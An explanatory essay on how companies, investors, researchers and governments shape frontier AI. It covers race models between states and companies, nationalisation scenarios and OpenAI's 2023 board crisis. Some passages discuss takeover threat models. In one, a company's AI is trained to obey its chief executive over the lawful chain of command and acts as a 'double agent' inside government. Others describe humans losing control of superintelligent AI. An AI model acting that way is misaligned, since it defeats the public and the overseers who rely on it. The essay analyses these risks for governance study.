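# Companies, investors and governments: who shapes frontier AI development

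## Who steers frontier AI development, and by what means

A small number of private companies train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), puts the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the lead, with Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek also in contention.

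The United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent, according to *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (GPUs are the processors on which developers train and run models). These shares partly support the common description of the field as a race between the two countries. But the location of the chips doesn't determine who decides how to use them, and Segal also counts "the overwhelming influence of the private sector" as a defining feature of the AI age.

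### What a frontier company needs

Training a frontier model takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, and few firms can supply it. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, though Gertz and Kilcrease cite estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that other designers had about a third of the market by the end of 2025. Most of the factories that can make the best chips are in Taiwan and belong to TSMC. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have historically held about two thirds of the cloud market, where developers without enough data centres of their own rent capacity. Any of these firms can make a customer wait, and a government can forbid the sale. Anthropic spreads the risk by training on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, although Google also competes with it.

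A developer has the market to itself for at most a few months after releasing a new model. Then a rival releases a better one, or someone releases an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) that performs about as well at far lower cost. Gertz and Kilcrease report that documents for investors project that Anthropic will become profitable in 2028 and OpenAI in 2030. Until then, both companies depend on investors willing to cover their losses, including venture capitalists, private equity firms and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds).

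Researchers and engineers who can build frontier models are scarce too, and companies have offered some of them pay in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company also needs building permits and grid connections for data centres, export licences for some foreign sales, and the legal freedom to release the models it trains. State and local governments in the United States have begun to oppose new data centres.

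Customers also influence what AI companies build through what they will pay for. Gertz and Kilcrease sort the market into enterprises, consumers, governments and the AI company itself, which may use a model internally to write the code for the next one. A power utility faces regulators and perhaps lawsuits if an AI system fails, so it has reason to pay for reliability. A consumer has little reason to care whether a chatbot makes cyberattacks on other people easier. Governments are very cautious buyers, but they may also press a company to remove safeguards. Models for internal use get much less outside scrutiny than those on sale.

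Gertz and Kilcrease argue that competition could push AI developers towards safer products if enterprises turn out to be the most lucrative customers. They admit that such a market is still speculative. Only 18 percent of American businesses used AI in the Census Bureau surveys they cite. Businesses that want the safer product also can't easily identify it from the technical documents that developers publish.

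### Four groups and what they can do

The companies hold the most direct power because they choose what to train, which safeguards to add and who can use the result. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of unknown software vulnerabilities, and restricted access to approved users for cyber defence work. Gertz and Kilcrease stress that such safeguards are discretionary, so another company with the same model could have chosen differently. The companies also understand their models better than regulators do, which Segal thinks could leave governments unprepared for a sudden advance.

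Investors can withhold money, sell their shares or vote. Voting control, the power to decide shareholder votes or appoint directors, can differ considerably from ownership stake. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes, so other shareholders can sell their shares but have little power to overrule him.

Investors have so far done little to restrain capital spending by selling shares. Early in 2026 the share prices of the big American cloud companies fell after they reported $660 billion of planned capital spending. By July, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), they had raised their plans to between $720 billion and $745 billion. The only cut it records in October, $5 billion at Microsoft, came from late deliveries of capacity. That same week Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $500 billion of market value in a day. *Why Big Tech earnings are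 a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) attributes the loss to earnings and revenue below forecasts. Alphabet had just left its spending plan for the year unchanged at $195 billion to $205 billion.

Investors may be gaining influence, though, because the companies are using up their own cash. The Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* finds that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta generated $498 billion of cash from operations in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment. A year earlier they had $144.3 billion left over. Alphabet now plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. A company that has to raise money every year can't ignore a falling share price for as long as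 one that builds from its own earnings.

Some investors are also suppliers. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and its investments in OpenAI came with commitments from OpenAI to buy Nvidia chips. This gives Nvidia influence over OpenAI as both an investor and a supplier, but little reason to slow OpenAI down, because Nvidia benefits from its growth.

Researchers can leave, refuse work or publish what they know. Whatever power they have comes from their scarcity. A company that offers one person hundreds of millions of dollars presumably thinks it would be hurt by losing them. But a researcher who leaves may simply take their skills to a competitor, and the project usually goes on. Researchers probably have the most influence when many of them threaten to leave together, or when something they publish leads a board, court or legislature to intervene.

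Governments have the widest choice of means:

- They buy, and can attach conditions or refuse to buy. The harshest American version is a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that allows agencies to exclude a supplier's products from government systems and contracts. The Pentagon has used it against Anthropic.
- They license, for instance when they approve a data centre.
- They impose export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons.
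- They can own shares in a company.
- They legislate, sometimes through one of the other means. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a bill under which the secretary of defense would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors. It would reach the companies through the Pentagon's purchasing.

How well these means work depends partly on how many companies develop frontier AI. Gertz and Kilcrease argue that a single dominant company could tightly control who uses its models, but society would depend on it too heavily for a government to regulate it normally. With very many suppliers, nobody could control access. They expect a handful of large firms, which would leave room for voluntary commitments and codes of practice as long as competition doesn't push the firms to cut corners on safety.

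### Private and public money

Spending gives a rough idea of who carries the work, but the available figures count quite different things.

- Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending in calendar year 2026, by Fitzgerald's October count. This is everything they build and equip, Amazon's warehouses included, though Finance.ua reports that most of the recent money went on chips and data centres.
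- For fiscal year 2026 the White House requested $2.8 billion for federal AI research and development, according to NSTC's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The figure includes defence laboratories but leaves out purchases of AI products. More than a quarter of it belongs to the National Institutes of Health. Adding up the same document's tables gives about $4.2 billion for 2025, so the request was a cut, although agencies tend to end up spending more than the White House requests.
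- For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, MeriTalk reports, of which $46 billion would go over several years to a "sovereign AI arsenal". DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned data centres and chips. Neither outlet explains how the two sums relate.
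- On the civilian side, the 2027 request has $1.2 billion for AI at the Energy Department, as GovExec (2026) reports.

The four companies plan to spend roughly 260 times the federal research request. That ratio overstates the difference because it compares buildings and machines with research programmes, but no reasonable correction would close the gap. Including the $46 billion for the Pentagon's arsenal would narrow it only a little, since that is about 6 percent of what the four companies plan to spend in one year.

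The Pentagon also doesn't have the $46 billion yet. The administration put it into a reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and House appropriators called this funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) reported that by mid-October Congress had passed neither that bill nor final appropriations for 2027. Stopgap funding was still in force on 19 November, when DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) appeared. If Congress approves the money, the Pentagon will join the companies in buying advanced chips, while it works to bring commercial models into military use.

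Governments led the early development of previous strategic technologies. European academics supplied the first ideas for nuclear energy, but the American government built the bomb through the Manhattan Project, and private companies began running civilian reactors only after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Firms such as DuPont built and operated plants for the Manhattan Project, but the government had set the purpose and was the only customer. Public money also drove early work on space exploration and the internet. With AI, companies are learning what the technology can do and what its dangers are while already selling it.

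All these figures are American. Segal writes that in China the Communist Party is in charge and directs private effort towards its own goals, although the interests of the technology companies and the state do not always overlap.

### How states and companies strengthen or weaken each other

Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that states and AI companies can strengthen as well as weaken each other. Much of the literature treats the two as opponents, and the spending alone might suggest that companies are pushing the state aside. Singh and Reuel define power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. They sort cases by who acts and whether the other side gains or loses, and study one example of each type.

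| Who acts | The other side gains power | The other side loses power |
|---|---|---|
| State | Deregulation and Stargate under Trump | The EU's digital laws |
| Company | DeepSeek in China | Meta and election interference |

Trump returned to office in 2025 and repealed Biden's order on AI safety. He also backed Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure by 2029. Singh and Reuel classify this as a case of a state strengthening companies, and describe the investment as led by the private sector. A government can go further by treating a company as a national champion and promoting it as serving the country's strategic interests.

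The European Union, by contrast, can fine large platforms up to 6 percent of annual turnover under its Digital Services Act, and its AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets safety and transparency duties for others. Singh and Reuel argue that DeepSeek strengthens the Chinese state because government services use its models and it censors answers on subjects such as Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

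The Meta example is the weakest of the four. Russia set out to weaken the United States by interfering in the 2016 election, and Meta owned the platforms that Russian operators used. Singh and Reuel concede that they can't easily distinguish a company's deliberate actions from outsiders' use of its products. They also have no measure of how much power shifts, and they leave out later effects. For example, a government that relies on a company for surveillance may become unable to do without it after some years. One measure can also fall under two headings, as when an export control costs a chip designer its Chinese sales and leaves more chips for American developers. The scheme is useful mainly as a reminder to check both directions.

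### The language of national rivalry

Nationalist framing presents AI development as a contest between nations that one's own country must win. Early in his second term, Trump issued an order, quoted by Singh and Reuel, that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Companies also use this language to further their own interests, though the rivalry may be real. OpenAI and Google cited American leadership in AI as one reason the administration should relax copyright restrictions on training data.

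A state-centred race model is something else: an account of AI competition in which countries are the players and companies are their instruments or don't appear at all. Some of these accounts are formal mathematical models. One can hold such a model without wanting either country to win, and test it against events. For any particular decision, that means asking:

- Who decided? The person or body with the formal power to say yes is often not the one who announced the decision.
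- Who could have stopped it? Suppliers, shareholders, staff and courts all count here if they had the means, including those who chose not to act.
- What would a model with only the United States and China in it have predicted? Such a model should get credit where it does well. American limits on chip sales to China are roughly what one would expect from it.
- What did national rivalry change? The comparison is with what the same people would have done anyway. OpenAI and Google had commercial reasons to want looser copyright rules whatever China did, so in that instance the rivalry mostly gave them a better argument.

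## How models of a race between states treat companies

The usual worry about a race to build AI is that competitors will neglect safety for fear of coming second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this. Its players are "teams", which can be countries, companies or university laboratories, and the equations are the same for all of them. Anyone who applies the model to the United States and China is therefore choosing to treat countries as the teams. That choice affects the result, because the danger in the model depends on how many teams there are, how far apart they are in the race and how much they mind losing to one another.

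### The model

Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins as long as nothing goes wrong, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

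Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going slightly below s − Δ, because it has to make up for its lower capability. The second team then wins and succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind instead, the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team gets s(1 − e). Staying behind is at least as good when

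s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader picks the highest level that satisfies this, so s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. At any higher level the two teams would keep undercutting each other until they got down to it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

The condition is about what the second team wants, so e is the second team's enmity. In this model, an American leader's safety depends on how much its Chinese competitor would mind an American victory, not on how much the leader fears a Chinese one.

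Averaging over all possible gaps gives the risk of the race as a whole. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives a 67 percent chance of disaster. Cutting the enmity to 0.5 lowers this to 42 percent. Adding teams raises the risk, because the best two are then likely to be closer together. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 75 percent for three teams and 88 percent for seven. Gertz and Kilcrease name seven companies as leaders or contenders at the frontier, so counting companies instead of countries makes the same race look considerably more dangerous.

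The percentages don't mean much because they depend on how far the teams differ in skill, and nobody knows the right value for AI. If the differences are large, a team gains little by skimping on safety, and the danger falls.

Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk for the same two teams at full enmity is 50 percent instead of 67. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this state, since groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies that release a new model every few months and test each other's models are presumably much closer to full information.

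### A foreign rival and a domestic one

In the paper, all teams share one value of e, though a footnote suggests different levels of enmity as a refinement. The example below, which is not from the paper, applies that refinement with invented numbers.

In this example, an American company leads the race. A Chinese company is 0.4 behind and would find an American success as bad as a disaster, so its enmity is 1. A second American company is 0.05 behind. It would lose customers and prestige if the leader won, but it would remain under the same laws and government, so its enmity is 0.3. Each rival limits the leader's safety to Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's lead over that rival and e is the rival's enmity, and the leader has to stay under the lowest limit.

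| Rival | Distance behind the leader (Δ) | Rival's enmity (e) | Ceiling on the leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second American company | 0.05 | 0.3 | about 0.17 |
| Second American company, after an appeal to national solidarity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

If the Chinese company were the only rival, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Competition from the second American company lowers the leader's safety level to about 0.17 and raises the chance of disaster to 83 percent. At that level, the Chinese company no longer matters, because it is too far behind to overtake the leader even by dropping every precaution.

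A two-country model would treat the American companies as one player and give the 60 percent figure. It would also attribute the leader's haste to the other country, when the cause is now another company in the leader's own country.

Now suppose that the American companies see each other as partners in a national effort, and the domestic enmity falls to 0.05. The second American company would no longer risk a disaster to win, the Chinese company would set the limit again, and the leader's safety would rise back to 0.4. Any domestic enmity below 0.125 would have this effect. So would a merger of the two American companies, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. Nationalist framing can therefore make a race safer, at least in this model, which counts against the view that such framing is purely harmful.

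But this depends on the Chinese company being far behind. If it were also 0.05 behind, it would hold the leader's safety down to 0.05, and solidarity among Americans would change nothing. Talk of a national contest may also raise enmity abroad. Suppose the Chinese company's enmity started at 0.5, which would allow the leader a safety level of 0.8. Solidarity at home would then raise the leader's safety from 0.17 to 0.8. But if the campaign that produced the solidarity also pushed the Chinese company's enmity up to 1, the leader's safety would reach only 0.4.

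The figure of 0.3 could easily be too low. Two American companies compete for the same customers, investors and staff, and may mind losing to each other more than to a foreign company that sells little in their market.

Nobody can measure Δ or e for real companies, so the example can't estimate how dangerous the actual race is. The model also treats winning as a single event that ends the race, and it assumes that safety always slows a team down. Gertz and Kilcrease's argument that business customers may pay for reliability goes against that assumption. The model also has no government that could set a minimum level of safety for several teams at once. The example does support the narrower point that when carelessness comes from close competition, a model that leaves out the closest competitors can get both the size and the source of the danger wrong.

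### What the policy proposals expect of companies

Most policy writing about the race concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence would be far more capable still. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

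The precedent of the Manhattan Project suggests that companies would be contractors, as DuPont was. A government that tried to repeat this with AI would start from a much weaker position, because companies already have the models, the researchers and many paying customers. The government would have to hire, buy or compel those companies before it had a project.

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the American government to get involved as AGI approached and bring the work into a national effort he called "the Project". In his account, companies lead the race until officials grasp what is at stake, and then work for the state.

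The reasoning behind this has three steps, which Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out under the name of the "dominance doctrine":

1. At some point AI can do most of the work of AI research. Progress then speeds up, and whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of mere months could be decisive.
2. The leader turns its better AI into better weapons and defences, such as superhuman hacking, drone swarms or a missile shield that makes an opponent's nuclear weapons useless.
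3. The leader can then disarm everyone else at little cost to itself. Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States would use this position to offer China a deal, in which China accepted limits on AI and received a share of the benefits and a promise that America wouldn't interfere in its affairs.

All three steps apply to whoever gets there first, whether that is a country or a company. If a few months' lead over China is decisive, then a company with a few months' lead over everyone else would also have a decisive advantage over its own government, unless the government had already taken control. The Project fills this gap in the argument only if it starts in time.

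In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also began from the fear that one state could gain a monopoly on superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues quote their warning that such a state might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. They proposed deterrence, under which a state that tried to obtain the monopoly should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

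The obvious targets of such sabotage are data centres, and private companies own most of the important ones in the United States. But China would address its threats to the American government, and they could work only if that government knew what the companies were training and could stop them. A company might also carry on because it believed its government would protect it. Nuclear deterrence didn't have this problem, because the governments that received the threats owned the weapons.

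Opponents of a race between the United States and China often still treat the two countries as the main players. Rendall and colleagues, who address their advice to the United States, argue that a race would be dangerous in three ways: the rival might win it, it might lead to war, and humans might lose control of superintelligent AI. But the third danger doesn't require a second country, because two American companies could lose control of an AI by cutting corners to beat each other.

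They also write that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American companies must be hurrying for some other reason. Fear of what China might do later could be part of it, but the more obvious candidate is their competition with each other for customers and investors.

### Scenarios that include companies

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), gives a large role to a fictional American company, OpenBrain, but still predicts a race between the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) stress in *Against racing to AGI* that the scenario doesn't endorse such a race.

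The story has two endings. In "Slowdown", developers restrain the technology and the results are wonderful. In "Race", the Americans press on because they believe they would otherwise lose catastrophically to China, and humans end up losing to the machines. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses the story as "speculative science fiction". For thinking about who decides, the story has one advantage over a model with only two countries, because it shows that the company does the work and creates the danger, while the rivalry between states provides a reason not to stop it.

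A role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising can unfold in more than one way. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play as states and two as technology companies. In each turn, every team divides up its research effort and takes up to two policy actions that it invents, such as signing a treaty, poaching researchers or stealing a rival's model. It can keep some of these actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

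The facilitators saw three kinds of race. Some ran purely between companies, especially where governments gave them a free hand and ignored the risks. In most games the states raced through companies by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority of games the states competed directly, which often required nationalisation because the companies were better at research. (Gruetzemacher and colleagues count partnerships as a form of nationalisation too, so they don't draw a sharp line between the last two.)

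By the end of a game, the players had typically formed an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, each including its own country's companies. The losing bloc often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. A two-player model describes this last phase fairly well. It is much less accurate for the earlier turns, when companies raced each other, recruited each other's researchers and told governments how important safety was while often neglecting it themselves.

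In games where the race narrowed to two American companies and they neglected safety to beat each other, China became more likely to attack. The domestic race caused the international crisis there, so a model that starts with two hostile states would have the order of events backwards.

The finding that companies outpaced governments is partly a result of the game's design, because the designers wrote rules under which companies race ahead unless governments act early. The designers also ran the games, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most groups included people who worked on AI or its governance, or were training to, and who would have already known the story of the two blocs. The games are useful for showing how a race between companies could turn into one between states, but not for estimating how likely that is.

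The four-team format also leaves out investors and chip suppliers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried other kinds of team in early versions, and found that teams with neither advanced research nor the power to govern it had little effect on the outcome. That seems less true of Nvidia, or of the shareholders whose money the companies need, than of a small country.

State decisions dominate some parts of these stories. In a simulation described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. No company can ban its competitors' exports, and a company that ignored a ban would break the law.

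### The objection that the race is between companies

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on the risks of AI, has challenged the two-country description most directly. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that the existing race to AGI is mainly between companies headquartered in the United States. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that the idea of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he found the strong version of this idea almost exclusively in the West. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he and his co-authors later traced how technology companies promoted the idea.

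Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't believe that the two countries are racing to AGI, even if some people talk and perhaps act as though they were. The Wire China calls the race story powerful but misleading, and points out that the leading AI companies are the ones investing hundreds of billions of dollars in reaching AGI.

Some evidence is less favourable to Ó hÉigeartaigh. Alibaba's chief executive has described AGI as the company's primary objective, so the competitors who want to win aren't all American, though this example also supports half of his case, since Alibaba is a company. The Chinese government has announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI and robotics, and has reportedly warned leading Chinese AI figures against travelling to the United States. Amadori and colleagues take these as signs of growing interest from the superpowers. But a government can spend heavily on AI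 for ordinary economic reasons without trying to build superintelligence before anyone else.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also writes that AI may at some point become capable enough for the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power. Aschenbrenner believes something close to this. They disagree mainly about the present, and about whether acting as if the race had already started would help. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that acting this way would encourage everyone to put speed before safety.

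Chesterman (2025) suggests in *Silicon Sovereigns* that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between East and West or North and South. The kind of machine learning behind ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Around 70 percent of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from about 20 percent two decades ago. In 2021 Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the American government allocated to non-defence academic research in AI.

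These figures are good evidence of who builds AI, but weaker evidence of who would win a confrontation, because a government doesn't need its own researchers to withhold an export licence or send in inspectors. Chesterman also gives examples of weak enforcement, and describes government lawyers as hopelessly outgunned when they try to apply competition and copyright law to technology companies. He mentions the counterargument that some authoritarian governments co-opt technology companies to strengthen themselves, but thinks this typically amounts to outsourcing government work or buying tools for surveillance and repression. Even so, a state that can make companies do its surveillance has some power over them.

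Chesterman compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. The comparison also supports the opposing view, that states can take power back from companies. The East India Company was able to act like a state for a long time, but in 1858, after a large rebellion in India, the British Crown took over its territories and army.

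### Could governments take the companies over?

The best defense of the two-country model is that companies have only as much independence as governments allow them. On this view, it doesn't matter that OpenAI and Google are competing with each other now, because each government will commandeer its own companies when the stakes become high enough, and the race will then be between states.

Much depends on what "commandeer" means. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an article from June 2026, treats the seizure of a company as the far end of a long scale. It expects the United States to move along that scale in stages:

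1. The government finds out what the companies are doing, through mandatory reports, evaluations of models and disclosure of large computing clusters.
2. It gains a say over some decisions, such as who may use a dangerous model or whether a company may release one.
3. It works inside the companies' operations, with secure facilities, classified projects and a right to priority when chips or power are scarce.
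4. It takes a company over, but only if the earlier stages have failed or a crisis has struck.

According to The Cairo Review, a process of "soft nationalization" is already under way. The first stage began in 2023, when President Biden's order on AI safety used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of powerful models share their safety-test results with the government. Trump repealed the order, but according to the article his administration has gone further, from oversight towards operational control. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which the article describes as early contingency planning.

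Four kinds of event could lead the US government to take control of AI companies sooner. A model might cross a widely recognised threshold of danger, for example in hacking or biology. Officials might discover a major advance too late. The armed forces might come to depend on models that a company could withdraw. Or China might achieve a breakthrough. Only the last involves the race with China, so the government could take control of a company because of what the company had built, or because it refused a Pentagon request, even with no foreign rival close behind.

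An outright takeover would be difficult. The government would have to settle questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, competition law and constitutional law, probably in a hurry. The companies also have cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products that officials have no experience of managing. According to the Cairo Review, AI companies are therefore more likely to come to resemble defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances and an obligation to put the government first in a crisis.

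Researchers are a further obstacle. The government can seize chips and a model's files, but it can't make the people who trained the model keep working, let alone keep having ideas, and some of them could afford to retire immediately.

Beijing faces the same problem, even though it has many more ways to pressure companies and less need to own them. It could tighten licensing, direct the supply of computing power or place more party officials inside a company before considering formal seizure. The article suggests Beijing might resort to seizure if an indispensable company resisted guidance, if war threatened over Taiwan, or if an American laboratory crossed a dangerous threshold first. But a company whose best engineers leave because of bureaucracy could fall behind even with all the chips the state can give it.

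The reply is probably right about what governments could do in an emergency, but a two-country model may not describe what happens before one. Under soft nationalisation, a company still chooses what to train and when, although officials monitor its decisions and sometimes block them. Two American companies in that position would remain close rivals, which is the condition that caused the problem in the invented example. To remove that condition, a government would have to merge the companies or impose the same minimum safety standard on both.

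The expectation of a takeover could also produce the race it assumes. The Cairo Review warns that each country reads the other's supervision of companies as a sign of militarisation. Chinese analysts see American AI engineers working with intelligence agencies and conclude that the companies belong to a national-security project. Many American analysts assume that Beijing already effectively controls Chinese laboratories. Company leaders add to the expectation of a takeover when they compare AI to nuclear weapons, because few people would leave nuclear weapons in private hands. Enmity is fixed in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, but in reality it may rise each time either government prepares for the other's success.

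### Could a company outgrow its government?

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, considers whether a takeover could come too late. The leading American developers have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and their products are fairly interchangeable. She thinks this could change quickly once AI does most AI research. If progress becomes much faster, a three-month lead would represent far more progress than it used to, and a company with a small lead could soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

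That company might then sell its AI to the police and the armed forces, which would need it to defend themselves against other AI systems, perhaps including the company's own. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive over the normal chain of command, the government would be relying on what were in effect double agents. Or the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. Cotra thinks these weapons could plausibly threaten the American military.

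This is Aschenbrenner's argument applied to a company instead of a country. Anyone who accepts the first two steps of the dominance doctrine has reason to take it seriously. Anyone who doubts that AI research can speed up so sharply, or who thinks factories and weapons tests will always take time, should doubt both versions.

One remedy would be to keep several companies level with each other, so that none could dominate. Cotra objects that this balance is hard to engineer and that a tighter race leaves less time for safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula shows the same effect on safety: as Δ, the gap between the first two teams, closes, the level of safety that the leader can maintain falls to zero. The arrangement that best protects a government from a single dominant company therefore also gives the companies the strongest reason to be careless.

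Cotra is more interested in two other measures. Companies would have to offer for sale any model that they use internally, so that none could keep a secret advantage. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training them to do otherwise. A third party would need to check compliance with both measures. Under the first, a company with a model too dangerous to release would have to either sell it or leave it unused. Governments worried about hacking or biological weapons might well object to the sale.

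A reader of her essay replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely and would bring its own problems of concentrated power. An American president who controlled the goals and release of every frontier model would not be a reassuring alternative to a chief executive who did.

Which of these outcomes is more likely may depend mostly on what officials know. A government can probably take control of a company while the government still has the stronger position, but it needs a reason to act, which it could easily miss if the company hasn't released its most powerful model. According to the Cairo Review, one event that would push Washington towards a takeover is a training run that officials learn about too late. In Cotra's scenario, the company might be able to refuse a takeover by the time officials found out.

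## Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic: founders, investors, trustees and staff

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and the directors choose the chief executive, so whoever holds most of the votes eventually controls the company. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried that investors would put profit before safety, so they tried to keep this power from them. OpenAI put its business under the control of a charity. Anthropic let a trust with no financial interest in the company choose most of its directors. Before selling shares to the public, it also gave its founders a majority of the remaining votes.

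### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take money from investors but capped their profits. The board could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority. Its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

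In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members, so four votes made a majority. Three members worked at the company: Sam Altman as chief executive, Greg Brockman as president and Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside it.

- Friday 17 November: Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave no details. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.
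- Saturday 18 November: Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and he began to negotiate with the board.
- Sunday 19 November: The talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.
- Monday 20 November: OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone. More than 500 of about 770 employees had signed by the morning and more than 700 by the evening. Sutskever was one of them.
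- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

The directors kept their legal power throughout these five days. They could have refused to resign, but they would then have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Microsoft's offer made that outcome believable, because 700 people could have moved there together. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology, so the staff wouldn't have had to start from nothing.

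It's hard to tell from the letter what the staff thought about safety. They owned shares in a company worth more than $80 billion, many were about to sell some, and Altman's dismissal threatened the share price. They may also have been loyal to him, or angry with a board that wouldn't explain itself. Whatever their motives, the researchers used their collective power to restore an executive whom a safety-minded board had tried to remove.

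Researchers who leave one at a time have had much less effect. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged the criticism, Leike moved to Anthropic, and OpenAI carried on. Anthropic's seven co-founders had more influence when they left OpenAI for good some years earlier. But they created its closest competitor, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a closer competitor reduces safety for everyone.

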